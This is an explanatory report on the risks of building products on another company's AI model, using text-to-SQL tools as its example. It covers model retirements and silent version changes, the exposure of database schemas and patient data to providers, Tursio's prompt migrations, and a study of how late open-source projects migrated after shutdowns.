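# Risks of building products on another company's AI model: version changes, data exposure and database schema leaks

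## How a product depends on another company's model

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on a wide range of text, code and images, that can answer questions, write software or summarise documents without separate training for each task. Most firms lack the money and hardware to build and run the strongest models, so a few companies, called providers, run them on servers they control and sell access. Providers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A builder is a company or developer whose product calls a provider's model through an API, an interface that takes requests from software and returns answers. A customer-service chatbot or a search box over a firm's accounts may work this way, often with no sign to the user that a second company is involved.

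The prompt is everything the builder's software sends to the provider in one request, and the user's own words may be only a small part of it. The builder is responsible to customers for the product, but the provider owns the model it depends on, decides when to change or withdraw that model, and receives whatever the prompt contains.

### One question and its route

Suppose a hospital has a tool that lets staff type questions in ordinary English and answers them from a database of patient records. There is demand for such a tool. For *EHRSQL*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2023) polled staff at a South Korean university hospital and collected questions about vital signs, prescriptions, the cost of treatments and survival rates after a diagnosis. They write that most hospital staff can reach records only through pre-set rules, and that asking a question outside those rules takes special training.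 The imagined tool removes that obstacle with text-to-SQL, which turns a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the standard database language.

The tool's database can use the layout of an example in *MaskSQL* (Abedini, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2025), which has three tables. *Patients* has columns for a patient number, name, HIV status, diagnosis and treatment; *Hospital* has a number, name and address; *Admissions* has an admission number, a patient number, a hospital number and a date. The patient number in *Admissions* links each admission to a row in *Patients*. This structure of tables, columns, data types and links is the schema. It contains no patient's data, but its table and column names can still be revealing.

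A nurse types, "How many HIV-positive patients did we admit last month?" Before sending the question to the model, the builder's software adds instructions, such as which dialect of SQL to write and today's date, which the model needs to interpret "last month". Lee and colleagues found that staff questions often contain such relative expressions of time. The software may also add examples of earlier questions paired with SQL that somebody has checked. Many enterprise deployments keep such pairs, according to *NIFT-SQL* (2026), which describes a method for finding the right tables in large databases. Finally, the software adds the schema, which it can read from the database's catalogue of tables and columns.

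For this question the prompt needs no patient records, because the model only writes the query and the hospital's database does the counting. If a user asks for a summary of patient 2041's treatment, however, the software fetches the relevant rows and puts them in a second prompt for the model to summarise, so the provider receives those records.

Even the counting question reveals something about the database. Abedini and colleagues point out, about a similar question, that the provider cannot reach the database or run the query, but the prompt has disclosed that there is a table of patients with a column for HIV status. A question can also reveal a fact about one person. Anyone who asks which drug patient 1234 received after a diabetes diagnosis has told the provider that patient 1234 has diabetes.

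Until the builder sends a prompt, it controls the wording, the tables and records included, and whether to send the prompt at all. After that, it relies on the provider's contract terms and whatever options the provider offers. For example, since October 2026 OpenAI has let administrators of eligible organisations use their account settings to accept the agreement that HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, requires of suppliers who handle patient data (OpenAI, *Changelog*).

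Several companies may handle a prompt, perhaps starting with the builder's own hosting company. The provider's suppliers may handle it too, and OpenAI's *Sub-processor list* of July 2026 names those it uses for API customers. Cloudflare carries web traffic through the data centre nearest the user. Microsoft, CoreWeave, Oracle, Google, Amazon and Cerebras supply cloud infrastructure. Snowflake provides a data warehouse, except for customers with zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider does not store prompts and answers after responding. If OpenAI's models flag content as a breach of its policies, OpenAI may share samples with outside moderators at companies such as TaskUs and Accenture. A single request does not necessarily pass through all of these companies. The builder can sometimes choose a region, but the provider picks the suppliers. Anthropic also uses several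 cloud companies and, unless a customer arranges otherwise, may route traffic through the US, Europe, Asia and Australia, while storing the data in the US.

The provider's router sends the request to a server running the model the builder named. Separate programs called safety classifiers screen for prohibited content, and a sampling step chooses the answer word by word from the probabilities the model computes. The builder chooses the model and perhaps a few settings, while the provider runs everything else.

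What comes back for the nurse's question is a piece of text like this:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT p.pid)
FROM Patients p JOIN Admissions a ON a.pid = p.pid
WHERE p.hiv_status = 'positive'
  AND a.date >= '2026-11-01' AND a.date < '2026-12-01';
```

The answer comes with a little information about the request. OpenAI's *API Overview* lists a request identifier, the processing time and the remaining usage allowance. None of these shows which supplier's hardware produced the answer, or whether a classifier or router has changed since the previous day.

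The builder's software can then check the query, run it on the hospital's database under whatever permissions the builder has set, and show the nurse a number. That number can still be wrong. If the database records HIV status as 1 or 0 but the query looks for the word "positive", some database systems will run the query without an error and count nobody. The database also can't answer every question. Staff in the hospital poll asked when a patient would next visit, which the database did not record, and the builder has to decide what its tool does with a question like that.

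### Why the schema has to go along

A SQL query works only if it uses the database's exact names. In *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) gave a model business questions and ran the SQL it wrote on a live Oracle database. Nearly every query failed until the researchers put the schema into the prompt. Without the schema, a model tends to write ORDERDATE for a column called O_ORDERDATE, and Oracle rejects the query. The researchers tested only GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model, and a stronger one might guess conventional names more often. But no model can work out an arbitrary name, such as a hospital's LAB_FLAG_07 column, from the question alone.

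Documentation explaining such a name is often missing as well. According to *NIFT-SQL*, table names, column names and the declared keys that link tables are often the only information available about a company's database. The builder therefore has to send the names that an outsider would most like to read. Where a database has hundreds of tables, the software can send only the few that seem relevant. Mishra and colleagues' tool does this, but sends the full schema when a question appears to span many tables and the tool can match only one or two.

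*Schema-Free Text-to-SQL* (Akgül, Kapahi and Muppidi, 2026) describes a system that works without schema documentation. It learns from logs of past queries which tables people use together, how those tables join, and which columns stand for which business terms. This spares the builder the documentation but doesn't make the structure any less sensitive, since old queries are full of table and column names.

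### Why a builder cannot keep an old model

Software has long relied on other people's code, mostly in the form of libraries, which are packages of ready-made functions. A builder who uses a library has a copy of it. If the maintainers publish a new version or abandon the project, the copy keeps working as before, with its old security holes, until the builder chooses to replace it. The builder can read the release notes, test the new version and decide against it.

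A builder who uses a hosted model has no copy of it to keep. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026), a study of applications whose models had been withdrawn by their providers, notes that a builder cannot pin a retired model and that every request fails on the shutdown date. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) adds that a library changes only when its user adopts a new version, whereas a hosted model's behaviour can change without the user adopting anything. OpenAI's client libraries, the small packages that help a builder's code call the API, follow semantic versioning, a numbering convention that signals when an update may break existing code. For the models, the same documentation page warns builders to expect changes in behaviour from one snapshot to the next.

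OpenAI says that some developers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by buying dedicated capacity. On its *Model deprecations* page, Anthropic commits to preserving the weights of retired models (the numbers learned in training that define a model) and says it hopes to make past models available again some day. Anyone can download an open-weight model and keep it as they would a software library, but they must run it themselves. A builder who calls a provider's own model through its ordinary API has none of these protections by default.

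### Snapshots, aliases and three kinds of change

Suppose the hospital tool's code uses the model name `claude-opus-4-5`. Under the naming scheme in Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, this is an alias, a name that the provider can point to a newer snapshot. A snapshot is a model version with a fixed identifier, here `claude-opus-4-5-20251101`, which ends in a date. Anthropic dropped the dates starting with its 4.6 generation, so `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a snapshot although it looks like an alias. OpenAI's `gpt-5.6`, however, is an alias for `gpt-5.6-sol`.

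Retirement is the most visible change. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.5 would retire on 22 January 2027. The announcement deprecated the model, which means it still answers until the retirement date but Anthropic no longer recommends it. After the model shuts down on that date, Anthropic calls it "retired", requests fail, and the hospital tool stops producing queries. Using the alias does not prevent this, because Anthropic lists it for retirement together with the snapshot. The date also depends on who sold the access. Amazon, which resells Claude models through its Bedrock service, sets its own schedule. Providers also differ in how much notice they promise, from months down to a couple of weeks for models they label as previews.

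A retired model usually has a successor, but switching to it can cause problems too. Anthropic recommends Claude Opus 5.5 in place of Opus 4.5. The builder could put the new name into the code and find that the tool still fails. Builders of text-to-SQL tools often lower the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each word, so that the same question produces nearly the same query each time. For its newer models, Anthropic's API rejects any request that changes this setting, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does not support a custom temperature either. Even when requests go through, the new model may interpret the nurse's question differently. A model that is better overall can still have regressions, which are tasks that the old version did correctly and the new one does not.

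In a silent change, the model behaves differently while the name the builder calls stays the same, though the provider may well announce the change somewhere. This can happen when a provider moves an alias to another model. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI pointed `chat-latest` to a newer model, and products calling that name got different answers without any change to their code. Google has similar "latest" names and emails developers before each switch. A provider can also change a model through a repair. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI fixed a fault that had degraded how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna handled images, without changing the models' names. It listed the fix in its changelog and suggested that builders who send images rerun their tests. Such a repair improves the model but can still disrupt a product whose builder had worked around the fault.

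A fixed snapshot reduces changes in a model's behaviour but doesn't eliminate them. Anthropic states that the weights behind an identifier stay the same, but that updates to the router, the safety classifiers or the sampling logic occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. These differences are hard to tell from chance from the outside. Chishti and colleagues saw a model's SQL function pass all their tests one day and fail one the next, and suspected a change in infrastructure. But they had run each prompt only a handful of times, through a website that shows no fixed version, so ordinary randomness would explain the result about as well. Providers can have the same difficulty. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that when server faults degraded Claude's answers in 2025, the early complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback.

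### Two directions of exposure

Changes to the model can stop the hospital tool from working. The tool can also leak information in two directions.

The prompt exposes the schema, the nurse's question and any retrieved records to the provider and its suppliers. This requires no attack, because the product works by sending the prompt. The harm depends on how long the provider keeps the data, which suppliers can read it, and whether a court or a thief later obtains it. Abedini and colleagues treat every remotely hosted model as untrusted for this reason. This assumption is strict, and a hospital with a good contract might not share it, but it fits institutions that cannot legally pass patient data to outsiders.

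A product can leak its database schema to its own users through its answers. A staff member who shouldn't know that the database records HIV status could learn it from a query the tool displays, from an error message that names a column, or by asking many innocent-looking questions and piecing together the hidden schema from the replies, which researchers call schema inference. These leaks can happen even if the provider does nothing wrong, so a contract that stops it storing prompts won't prevent them. A tool that hides every column name from its users may still send all of them to the provider.

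This report examines changes of model at Tursio, which sells database search, and at the software company Verint. It also covers a study of open-source applications after shutdowns, a comparison of two OpenAI models, and Anthropic's faults in 2025 and withdrawal of two models in 2026. The remaining cases are a court order and supplier breaches that affected data sent to OpenAI; an attack that reconstructs a hidden schema; MaskSQL, a defence that disguises names before a prompt is sent; and DORA, a European law on financial firms' technology suppliers. They were all chosen because each left a public record detailed enough to judge which practices reduced the risk, and because several involve finance or health care, where customers must be able to rely on the product.

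## Tursio: a database search product that had to change models twice

Tursio, a company in Bellevue, Washington, sells a product that answers questions about business databases in text, tables and charts, much as the imagined hospital tool does for patient records. By mid-2025 the product ran in more than 100 installations and handled thousands of questions a day. In *Prompt Migration*, Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) describe what happened when OpenAI retired the models it depended on. They all worked at Tursio, so this is the company's account of its own product.

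Tursio breaks each question into fragments and gives the model small jobs, such as picking out the conditions that rows must meet, instead of asking it for a whole SQL query at once. Tursio's own software then assembles the results into a query. In 2025, each question led to 33 model calls on average. Different jobs have different prompts, so a change of model can break the product in many places.

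### Three models in two years

Tursio built the product in 2023 on GPT-4-32k, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepted unusually long prompts. On 6 June 2024 OpenAI announced that it would shut this model down in a year, and Tursio moved to GPT-4.5-preview. On 14 April 2025 OpenAI announced that it would shut that model down too, with three months' notice. Tursio then moved to GPT-4.1, which it was using when Tripathi and colleagues wrote their paper in July 2025.

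| Model | Notice given | Shutdown | Tests passed with the original prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-32k | 6 June 2024 | 6 June 2025 | 100% |
| GPT-4.5-preview | 14 April 2025 | 14 July 2025 | 97.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 98% |

The first two pairs of dates match OpenAI's *Deprecations*, which also lists a suggested replacement for each retired model. OpenAI suggested replacing GPT-4-32k with GPT-4o. Two later snapshots of GPT-4o still work and are due to shut down on the same day as GPT-4.1, so a builder who took the suggestion could have avoided the second forced move in 2025. Tripathi and colleagues don't explain why Tursio chose a preview instead, though they note that OpenAI advertised better benchmark results and fewer invented facts than GPT-4o in the preview's release notes. OpenAI now advises against using previews for business-critical work unless the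 builder can migrate at short notice.

Tursio also had little time to spare in its second migration. OpenAI deprecated GPT-4.5-preview on 2025-04-14, the same date that appears in the identifier of GPT-4.1's snapshot, so Tursio probably could not test the replacement before the three months' notice began. Its first migration had taken a couple of months, and another at that pace would have used up most of the notice period.

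Tursio's later papers don't name the main model it has used since July 2025. *Making Databases Searchable with Deep Context* (Jindal, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) mentions two small reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, which turn query results into written answers. It also names GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 as versions that Tursio's migration method should help with. OpenAI has since set shutdown dates for all five models. The August 2026 version of OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 23 October 2026 for o3-mini and o4-mini, 11 December 2026 for GPT-5, January 2027 for GPT-4.1 and 1 April 2027 for GPT-5.1.

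OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require less. It gave three months for GPT-4.1, and its deprecation list gives no reason. On OpenAI's developer forum, a user complains in one thread title that the shutdown came without the required notice, and a user in another thread asks OpenAI to wait for a "genuine behavioral replacement". A builder who plans around six months' notice could get half that.

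### What broke when the prompts stayed the same

Before rewriting any prompts, Tursio's engineers ran their regression tests with the original prompts on all three models. GPT-4-32k got a perfect score, as expected, because they had stabilised the prompts on that model. The small drops to 98% and 97.3% on the other two models were enough to break the automated checks that new versions of the software go through before release.

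Both newer models invented column names. GPT-4.1 also simplified real names so that they no longer matched the schema, and it sometimes split a value at its underscores as if it were a name. The database normally rejects a query that uses an unknown column, so the user gets no answer, but the builder can see that something went wrong.

Missing ordering is harder to notice because the query still runs without an error. When a question asked how something changed "over time", GPT-4.1 tended to leave out ORDER BY, the SQL instruction that sorts the rows. If a nurse asks for the five most recent admissions and the query has no ORDER BY, the database can return any five, and the result will look plausible because the patients are real. The newer models also dropped filters that the question only implied, which makes a count too high, and they mistook a column called TIMES_LATE for a date or time.

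GPT-4.5-preview had all of GPT-4.1's faults and some new ones. It often returned answers the software could not read because they were not in the fixed format it expects. For example, it sometimes wrote that it could not find something where the program expected a list. These unreadable answers at least stop the process before a query reaches the database. The model also added sorting that nobody had asked for.

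### Rewriting the filter prompt

A filter is a condition that limits which rows a query uses, such as `hiv_status = 'positive'`. Tripathi and colleagues print a simplified version of the original prompt for extracting filters from a question, and the version that replaced it. The original prompt has three short instructions followed by examples.

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Output | No format stated, only examples | A labelled list in square brackets, with commas between items and an empty list if there are no filters |
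| Column names | Underscores, no quotation marks | The same, and the model must work out columns that the question only implies |
| Values | Nothing | Keep the user's wording and correct only obvious typing errors |
| Unstated filters | Nothing | Infer them from the most similar example question |

The rules address the failures fairly directly. Specifying the output format, including what to return when there is nothing to report, gives the model no reason to add a remark. A rule about keeping the user's wording should discourage the model from splitting values.

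According to the engineers, GPT-4 had been filling gaps in their instructions, usually correctly, so nobody had needed to write the missing rules down. OpenAI's prompting guide for GPT-4.1 warns that the newer model follows instructions more literally and infers fewer unstated ones, and that prompts written for other models may need changing. One of Tursio's new rules tells the model to make the inferences that GPT-4 had made without being told to.

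With the new prompts, GPT-4.1 passed every test. The explanation is plausible and agrees with the guide, but the team changed the format, rules and structure of the prompts together, so the result doesn't show which change was responsible. The team also doesn't report results for the new prompts on GPT-4.5-preview, so it is unclear how well the product worked while it ran on that model. The new prompts are also more expensive to run and harder to maintain, since some grew from a few lines to a page.

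### The testbed and the five steps

Regression tests help ensure that customers' existing uses keep working, but they are a weaker guide to how a new model will handle questions customers haven't asked before. Tursio therefore built a second set of tests, which it calls a migration testbed. The team derived its 110 questions from hundreds of production workloads and sorted them into three levels.

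Easy questions name their operations, such as "Show top 3 city by lineitem count before Dec 2003". Moderate questions are variations on the easy ones, and the team preferred those that had failed in earlier testing. Hard questions leave some details implicit. For example, "List employees having more than 5 tasks over last two months" implies a count and a date range but doesn't name a column for either. Many of the hard questions came from tests that had failed when the model changed, so the set concentrates on known weak points. The software can partly generate the questions, but a person has to check that each makes sense.

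The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the testbed on the new model and note which tasks fail.
2. Update the prompts for those tasks.
3. Use the provider's prompting guide to learn how prompts for the new model should differ.
4. Run the testbed again, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until everything passes.
5. Run the regression tests. If any fail, extend the testbed and start again from step 1.

Tursio calls this work prompt migration, and says its procedure cut the time for a migration from a couple of months to a couple of weeks. Some of that saving may come from practice, because by then the engineers knew which prompts tended to break.

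The procedure has no deadline and no way to return to the old model. Under the *Model Migration Process* at GitLab, which makes tools for software developers, the team sets a due date at least two to four weeks before the provider's cutoff. GitLab's older *AI Model Migration Playbook* has developers put the new model behind a feature flag, a setting that lets them switch back quickly if customers run into trouble. Switching back works only while the old model is still available, so a team that finishes migrating on the last day loses that protection.

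Builders also take a risk when they keep their tests with the model provider. OpenAI ran a hosted service called Evals for testing models and another for storing reusable prompts. In June 2026 it announced that both would shut down on 30 November. Builders who relied on them had to move their tests and prompts elsewhere while they were also replacing retired models.

### How much a perfect score proves

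Tursio's engineers wrote the questions, decided what counted as a right answer, and then edited the prompts until every answer passed. Because this process required a perfect score, the score is weak evidence of how the product would handle other questions. A stronger check would set some questions aside and use them only once, after the last edit. The regression tests partly serve this purpose, but under step 5 their failures also feed back into the testbed.

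The test set is also small. Even if its 110 questions were a random sample of what customers ask, a product that failed 2.7% of the time would pass all of them about one time in twenty. That failure rate is as large as the worst drop Tursio saw when it changed models. Tripathi and colleagues also don't say whether they ran each question more than once, and a single run can miss an intermittent failure.

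Jindal and colleagues acknowledge that the testbed has too few joins, which are queries that combine tables. Useful joins depend on each customer's database, and the team could not add many beyond those in its existing tests. This gap matters because the system is weakest at joins. On 1,534 questions from BIRD, a public text-to-SQL benchmark, with a language model as the judge, it got the ordering right 97% of the time but the joins only 78%. Even the nurse's question about last month's HIV-positive admissions needs a join between the patients and admissions tables.

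Tests that a customer writes are more informative. Jindal and colleagues report that experts at a supply-chain company wrote 192 questions about their data, and Tursio compiled 86% of them. When the experts set aside questions that relied on missing data or metrics, 94% of the results passed their validation. These figures come from a different time and database, so they don't measure the effect of a migration. But they show how much a builder's score on its own tests can differ from a customer's experience.

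Some errors also get past checks on the SQL. In *Tursio Database Search* (2026), Jain, a consultant to the company, tested the product on 103 banking questions. GPT-4.1 rated the answers relevant for 97.8% of simple questions, 90.0% of medium ones and 89.5% of hard ones. In most of the medium and hard failures, the database lacked the data and the product correctly replied that it had found nothing. But in one, the product was asked how credit card balances varied with members' age and described credit limits instead. Because credit limits are a real column with real numbers, only someone who compared the answer with the question would notice the error.

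### Thirty-three calls

The more model calls a question requires, the more reliable each call has to be. Suppose, for illustration, that each call succeeds 99.9% of the time and that failures are independent. The chance that all 33 calls succeed is then 0.999^33, or about 96.8%, so roughly three questions in a hundred would contain an error somewhere. If each call succeeded 99% of the time, only about 72% of questions would be free of error.

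These rates are invented, since Tursio has not published one for single calls. Real failures are also not independent, because a prompt that the new model misreads will tend to fail on the same kind of question every time, which concentrates the errors in fewer questions. Later steps catch some wrong answers but make others worse. Tripathi, Shetye and colleagues (2026), in *Tursio for Credit Unions*, warn that a wrongly inferred link between tables can pass silently through the later stages and produce a query that looks plausible but is wrong.

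The same paper reports four or five calls per question in production. If each call is correct 99.9% of the time, at least 99.5% of questions would be free of error. The paper doesn't explain the drop from 33 calls, and the two figures may not count the same calls. Still, each step a builder can do in ordinary code means one fewer prompt to migrate.

### Checks around the model

Much of Tursio's design assumes that the model will sometimes be wrong. When a customer connects a database, the software builds a map of its tables, columns, links and typical values. For each question, the model proposes pieces of a query, which are read by a parser, a program that accepts only text in a defined grammar. Tursio makes its parsers with a tool called ANTLR, and they always treat the same input the same way. The parser either turns the model's output into one of a limited set of operations or fails to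 read it.

The next step, which Jindal and colleagues call grounding, compares each column and value with the map. "Cust" becomes the customer column, and "revenue" may become the sales amount. The software also checks data types and whether a total or average makes sense for a column. This should catch most invented column names. But grounding looks for the closest match, so it could turn an obviously wrong name into a real column that the user didn't mean.

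Fixed rules then assemble the query, repair some common faults, such as a grouped query with nothing to add up, and insert filters that restrict which rows each user may see. An optional step then gives the query back to a language model, which may rewrite it with more advanced SQL. Jindal and colleagues say the rewriting preserves the security restrictions and that they check whether the new query compiles and is accurate, but they don't describe a separate check that the row filters are still there. A builder copying this design would be wise to add one, or to enforce the filters in the database, where a model cannot remove them.

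To limit the exposure of personal data, Tursio uses a model to find columns that contain it and excludes them when planning queries. On the company's own test data, detection had a recall of 95% and a precision of 91%. At these rates, in a hospital database with 40 such columns, Tursio would find 38, miss two and wrongly block about four others. The two missed columns could be enough to identify patients, so someone at the hospital should review the list. A column for HIV status might also stay available, because it doesn't identify anyone by itself.

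A model also helps detect sensitive columns. Jindal and colleagues don't say what information about each column that model receives, but they do say that a model writes column descriptions from names, statistics and sample values. If an outside provider hosts the model that writes the descriptions, the provider may receive some values before the software has decided which columns are too sensitive to use.

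The paper's section on enterprise readiness describes several ways to control this. A customer can install Tursio on its own servers, even on a network with no outside connection. Administrators can limit each group of users to certain tables, columns and rows, and the software logs all activity locally. Customers can also use their own account with a model provider, such as Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, or a model they host themselves.

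That last choice decides whether prompts leave the organisation. With an Azure OpenAI account, the software may run on the hospital's premises while the prompts go to Microsoft's servers. In CUInsight's *Corning Credit Union replaces weeks-long data requests with self-service search using Tursio* (2026), a press release, Tursio's chief executive says that the AI runs inside the credit union's security boundary and "nothing leaves that environment". That can be true of prompts only if the model runs there too, and the release doesn't name the model. An optional feature also calls the search company Perplexity to add outside information, such as market trends, to answers.

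Even when a customer hosts its own model, someone must adapt the prompts to it. If Tursio's customers choose many different models, the company may have to run its testbed on all of them.

Exclusion rules for database columns can also miss personal data in the prompts. Both the rewritten filter prompt and an example in the 2026 paper by Jindal and colleagues include a sample question with two numbers in the format of US social security numbers. It is unclear from either paper whether the numbers are invented. If a builder copies such examples from real questions, the provider receives somebody's identifier every time the software sends that prompt, whatever the user has asked. Each new model the builder tries during a migration receives it too. Builders can avoid this by using made-up values in examples and searching stored prompts for anything that looks like an identifier before sending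 them to a new provider.

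## What open-source applications did when their models were shut down

Tursio had regression tests, engineers who could rewrite prompts and, by its second migration, experience from the first. To see how a much broader group of builders coped, Kim searched GitHub, a website where developers store and share code, for changes that replaced a retired model. Most of those changes came after the model had stopped working. The providers had announced the retirements in advance, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google give very different amounts of notice.

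### How much notice providers promise

| | Stable models | Previews | Requests after the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months, or 3 for specialised variants and image models | Possibly only 2 weeks | Fail |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | No separate promise | Fail |
| Google | An "earliest" date at release, an exact date later | At least 2 weeks | Fail, or go to a newer model |

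In November 2025 OpenAI listed shutdown dates but did not yet promise any minimum notice. In August 2026 its three-month category covered specialised variants, such as coding models, and by November OpenAI had added image models. That month it announced that one of them, `gpt-image-2`, would shut down in exactly three months.

Anthropic gave about six months' notice for the models it deprecated in the first half of 2025, including Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3. Since December 2025 it has given 60 to 62 days each time, barely more than the minimum. For each active model, it also publishes a date before which it will not retire the model, usually a year after release. Builders can plan around that date, but they learn the actual retirement date only about two months ahead.

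Google's shutdown dates are looser. In late 2025, Google's *Gemini deprecations* listed February 2026 as the earliest shutdown date for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the model lasted until 1 June. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an earliest date of June 2026 and was still available in November. These delays give developers more time, but uncertain dates give them little reason to start migrating early, and those who do may find no stable replacement. On Google's developer forum, a developer with live products wanted to plan a migration before June but found only preview models to move to.

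Providers can shut down preview models at short notice. On 26 February 2026, Google announced that it would shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 9 March, 11 days later. Requests for it then went to the next preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Google has since started doing the same with stable models. Gemini 3.7 Flash became generally available on 13 August 2026, and on 8 October Google deprecated it and began sending its requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro followed on 1 December. Google gave 29 days' notice of that change and bills the requests at the new model's rates, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements. In September, Google had told users that the 2.5 models were not deprecated.

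Rerouting requests to a replacement model can spare builders a sudden outage, but the model then changes while its name stays the same, which is harder to notice than a shutdown. An outage may still occur if requests use settings that the replacement doesn't support. Google warns that the replacement for Gemini 2.5 Pro no longer supports some request settings, including those that control randomness.

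### The shutdowns of 2026

On 23 October 2026 OpenAI shut down GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, o1, o3-mini, o4-mini and several other models. It had announced the date on 22 April, in what Kim calls the largest deprecation notice so far. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026), an article on a technology website, counts seventeen identifiers. Six are for fine-tuned models, which are copies of a provider's model that builders have trained further on their own examples.

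OpenAI's email announcing the shutdowns wrongly listed a model that was staying among them. In *Deprecation notice*, the thread about the announcement on OpenAI's forum, a developer pointed out that the list named the alias `gpt-4-turbo` but not the snapshot behind it, so it was unclear whether the snapshot would be shut down too. Others complained about losing fine-tuned models that had taken them a long time to get right.

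Four days after the shutdown, Batista (2026, *Fim de uma era*) reported in the Brazilian magazine BIT that the models were gone and advised developers to look for the old model names in code, automations and third-party tools. The report does not estimate how many products failed. Kim's data don't cover the October shutdown because they were collected in September.

OpenAI plans to shut down six more models on 11 December 2026: GPT-5, its mini, nano and pro versions, o3 and o3-pro. It gave six months' notice. In August it recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement for GPT-5, but by November it had changed that to GPT-6.1 Sol.

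Builders who follow these recommendations soon have to switch again. When OpenAI shut down o1-mini in October 2025, it suggested o4-mini, which was shut down four days short of a year later. Builders who replaced the original GPT-4 snapshot with GPT-5, one of two options OpenAI suggested, in March 2026 will have to switch again less than nine months later.

Anthropic retired eight models on six dates in 2026, most recently Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, November 30 to December 11* (2026) lists that retirement alongside OpenAI's and Google's changes in the same two weeks. It warns that failures are most likely to go unnoticed in scheduled jobs that nobody watches.

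### How Kim found the migrations

A commit is a recorded change to a project's code, with a short message from the developer. Kim searched for commits from 2024 to September 2026 whose messages included both the name of a retired model and words such as "deprecated", "migrate" or "shutdown". The search found 22,555 commits from 17,703 projects, excluding copies of other projects.

Kim then compiled the providers' official announcement and shutdown dates and matched each commit to the model it named. The matching rules required a verb such as "replace" or "switch" and tried to exclude commits that moved to the retired model instead of away from it. This left 5,139 commits, of which 3,933 concerned models that providers had already shut down.

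Two researchers in Kim's group independently labeled 300 of the matched commits, with 50 from before the shutdown date and 50 from after it for each provider. They agreed that only 62% were real migrations. Most of the others updated documentation or lists of available models, or mentioned a model's name for unrelated reasons.

False matches were more common before shutdown than after it. Kim corrected for this by weighting each group of commits by the share that the researchers judged genuine. The correction raised the proportion of late migrations from 72% to 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 84%. A rise of that size means that a late commit was about 1.8 times as likely to be genuine as an early one.

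The search may still over-represent late migrations. A developer repairing a broken feature has good reason to name the retired model in the message, and one of the search terms, `model_not_found`, is itself an error. A developer who upgraded months earlier might write only "use the new model", which the search would miss. The search would also miss abandoned projects that never migrated, which would otherwise count as late. It is unclear which omission matters more.

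### Late does not always mean broken

The median migration came 39 days after the model shut down. Of the migrations made after the shutdown, 9% came within a week, 27% within a month, and just over half within three months.

An application usually stops working when its model is shut down, but some of these projects were no longer in use, and a few had probably stopped calling the model before anyone cleaned up the code. The two researchers classed 40% of the genuine late migrations as repairs to something in production, 45% as planned changes with no failure mentioned, and 14% as only tidying up lists of models. If those proportions hold for the whole set, about a third of all genuine migrations were late repairs. That is much lower than 82%, though some developers may have repaired a failure without mentioning it.

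Popular projects did no better. The reweighted share of late migrations was 82% both for projects with no stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like, and for projects with at least 100. Experience didn't help much either. Among 85 projects that went through two or more retirements, 73% of migrations were late both the first time and afterwards, although the median delay after the shutdown fell from 45 days to 22. With so few projects, Kim can rule out only a large improvement.

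### Does longer notice help?

After reweighting, 89% of migrations from Anthropic's models were late, compared with 66% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. Anthropic's short notice is a possible reason. Kim tested this with a logistic regression, a statistical model that here relates the odds of a late migration to the logarithm of the number of days' notice. The odds are the probability that a migration is late divided by the probability that it isn't.

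The reweighted coefficient on the log of notice is -1.36. Going from 60 to 180 days' notice triples it, and the natural log of 3 is about 1.10, so the change multiplies the odds of being late by e^(-1.36 × 1.10), or about 0.22. A late share of 89% means odds of 0.89/0.11, or 8.1. Multiplying by 0.22 gives odds of about 1.8, or a late share of roughly 64%. By this estimate, four more months of notice would help many builders, but nearly two-thirds would still be late.

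Kim left Google out of the main analysis because it doesn't publish when it announces a firm shutdown date. Including Google, and assuming it gives a year's notice for stable models, changes the coefficient to -0.95, and the same calculation then gives a late share of about 74%.

All of these numbers are correlations, and the individual retirements show why it is difficult to infer a cause from them. The shares here were calculated before reweighting.

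| Retired model or service | Provider | Days' notice | Late migrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Anthropic | 60 | 86% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Anthropic | 62 | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 62 | 79% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 114 | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | OpenAI | 181 | 59% |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 182 | 79% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | OpenAI | 183 | 97% |
| GPT-4o realtime preview | OpenAI | 234 | 71% |
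| Assistants API | OpenAI | 365 | 14% |

Every Anthropic retirement in this table had shorter notice than every OpenAI one, so the effects of notice and provider are hard to separate. Anthropic's users might migrate more slowly for other reasons, for example because they run more hobby projects, and that difference would appear in the regression as an effect of notice. Among the Anthropic retirements, the one with the longest notice had the highest share of late migrations. Three OpenAI models with almost identical notice had late shares ranging from 59% to 97%.

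Much of the apparent effect comes from the Assistants API, an older OpenAI service for building chat assistants, which got a full year's notice. Moving off it also meant rewriting code instead of changing a model name, and Kim notes that this may itself have encouraged planning. Without it, about 78% of migrations from OpenAI's listed models were late, compared with 86% for Anthropic's, even though OpenAI gave roughly three times the notice. The odds of a late migration were therefore about 0.56 times as high for OpenAI's models, a much weaker effect than the 0.22 from the regression.

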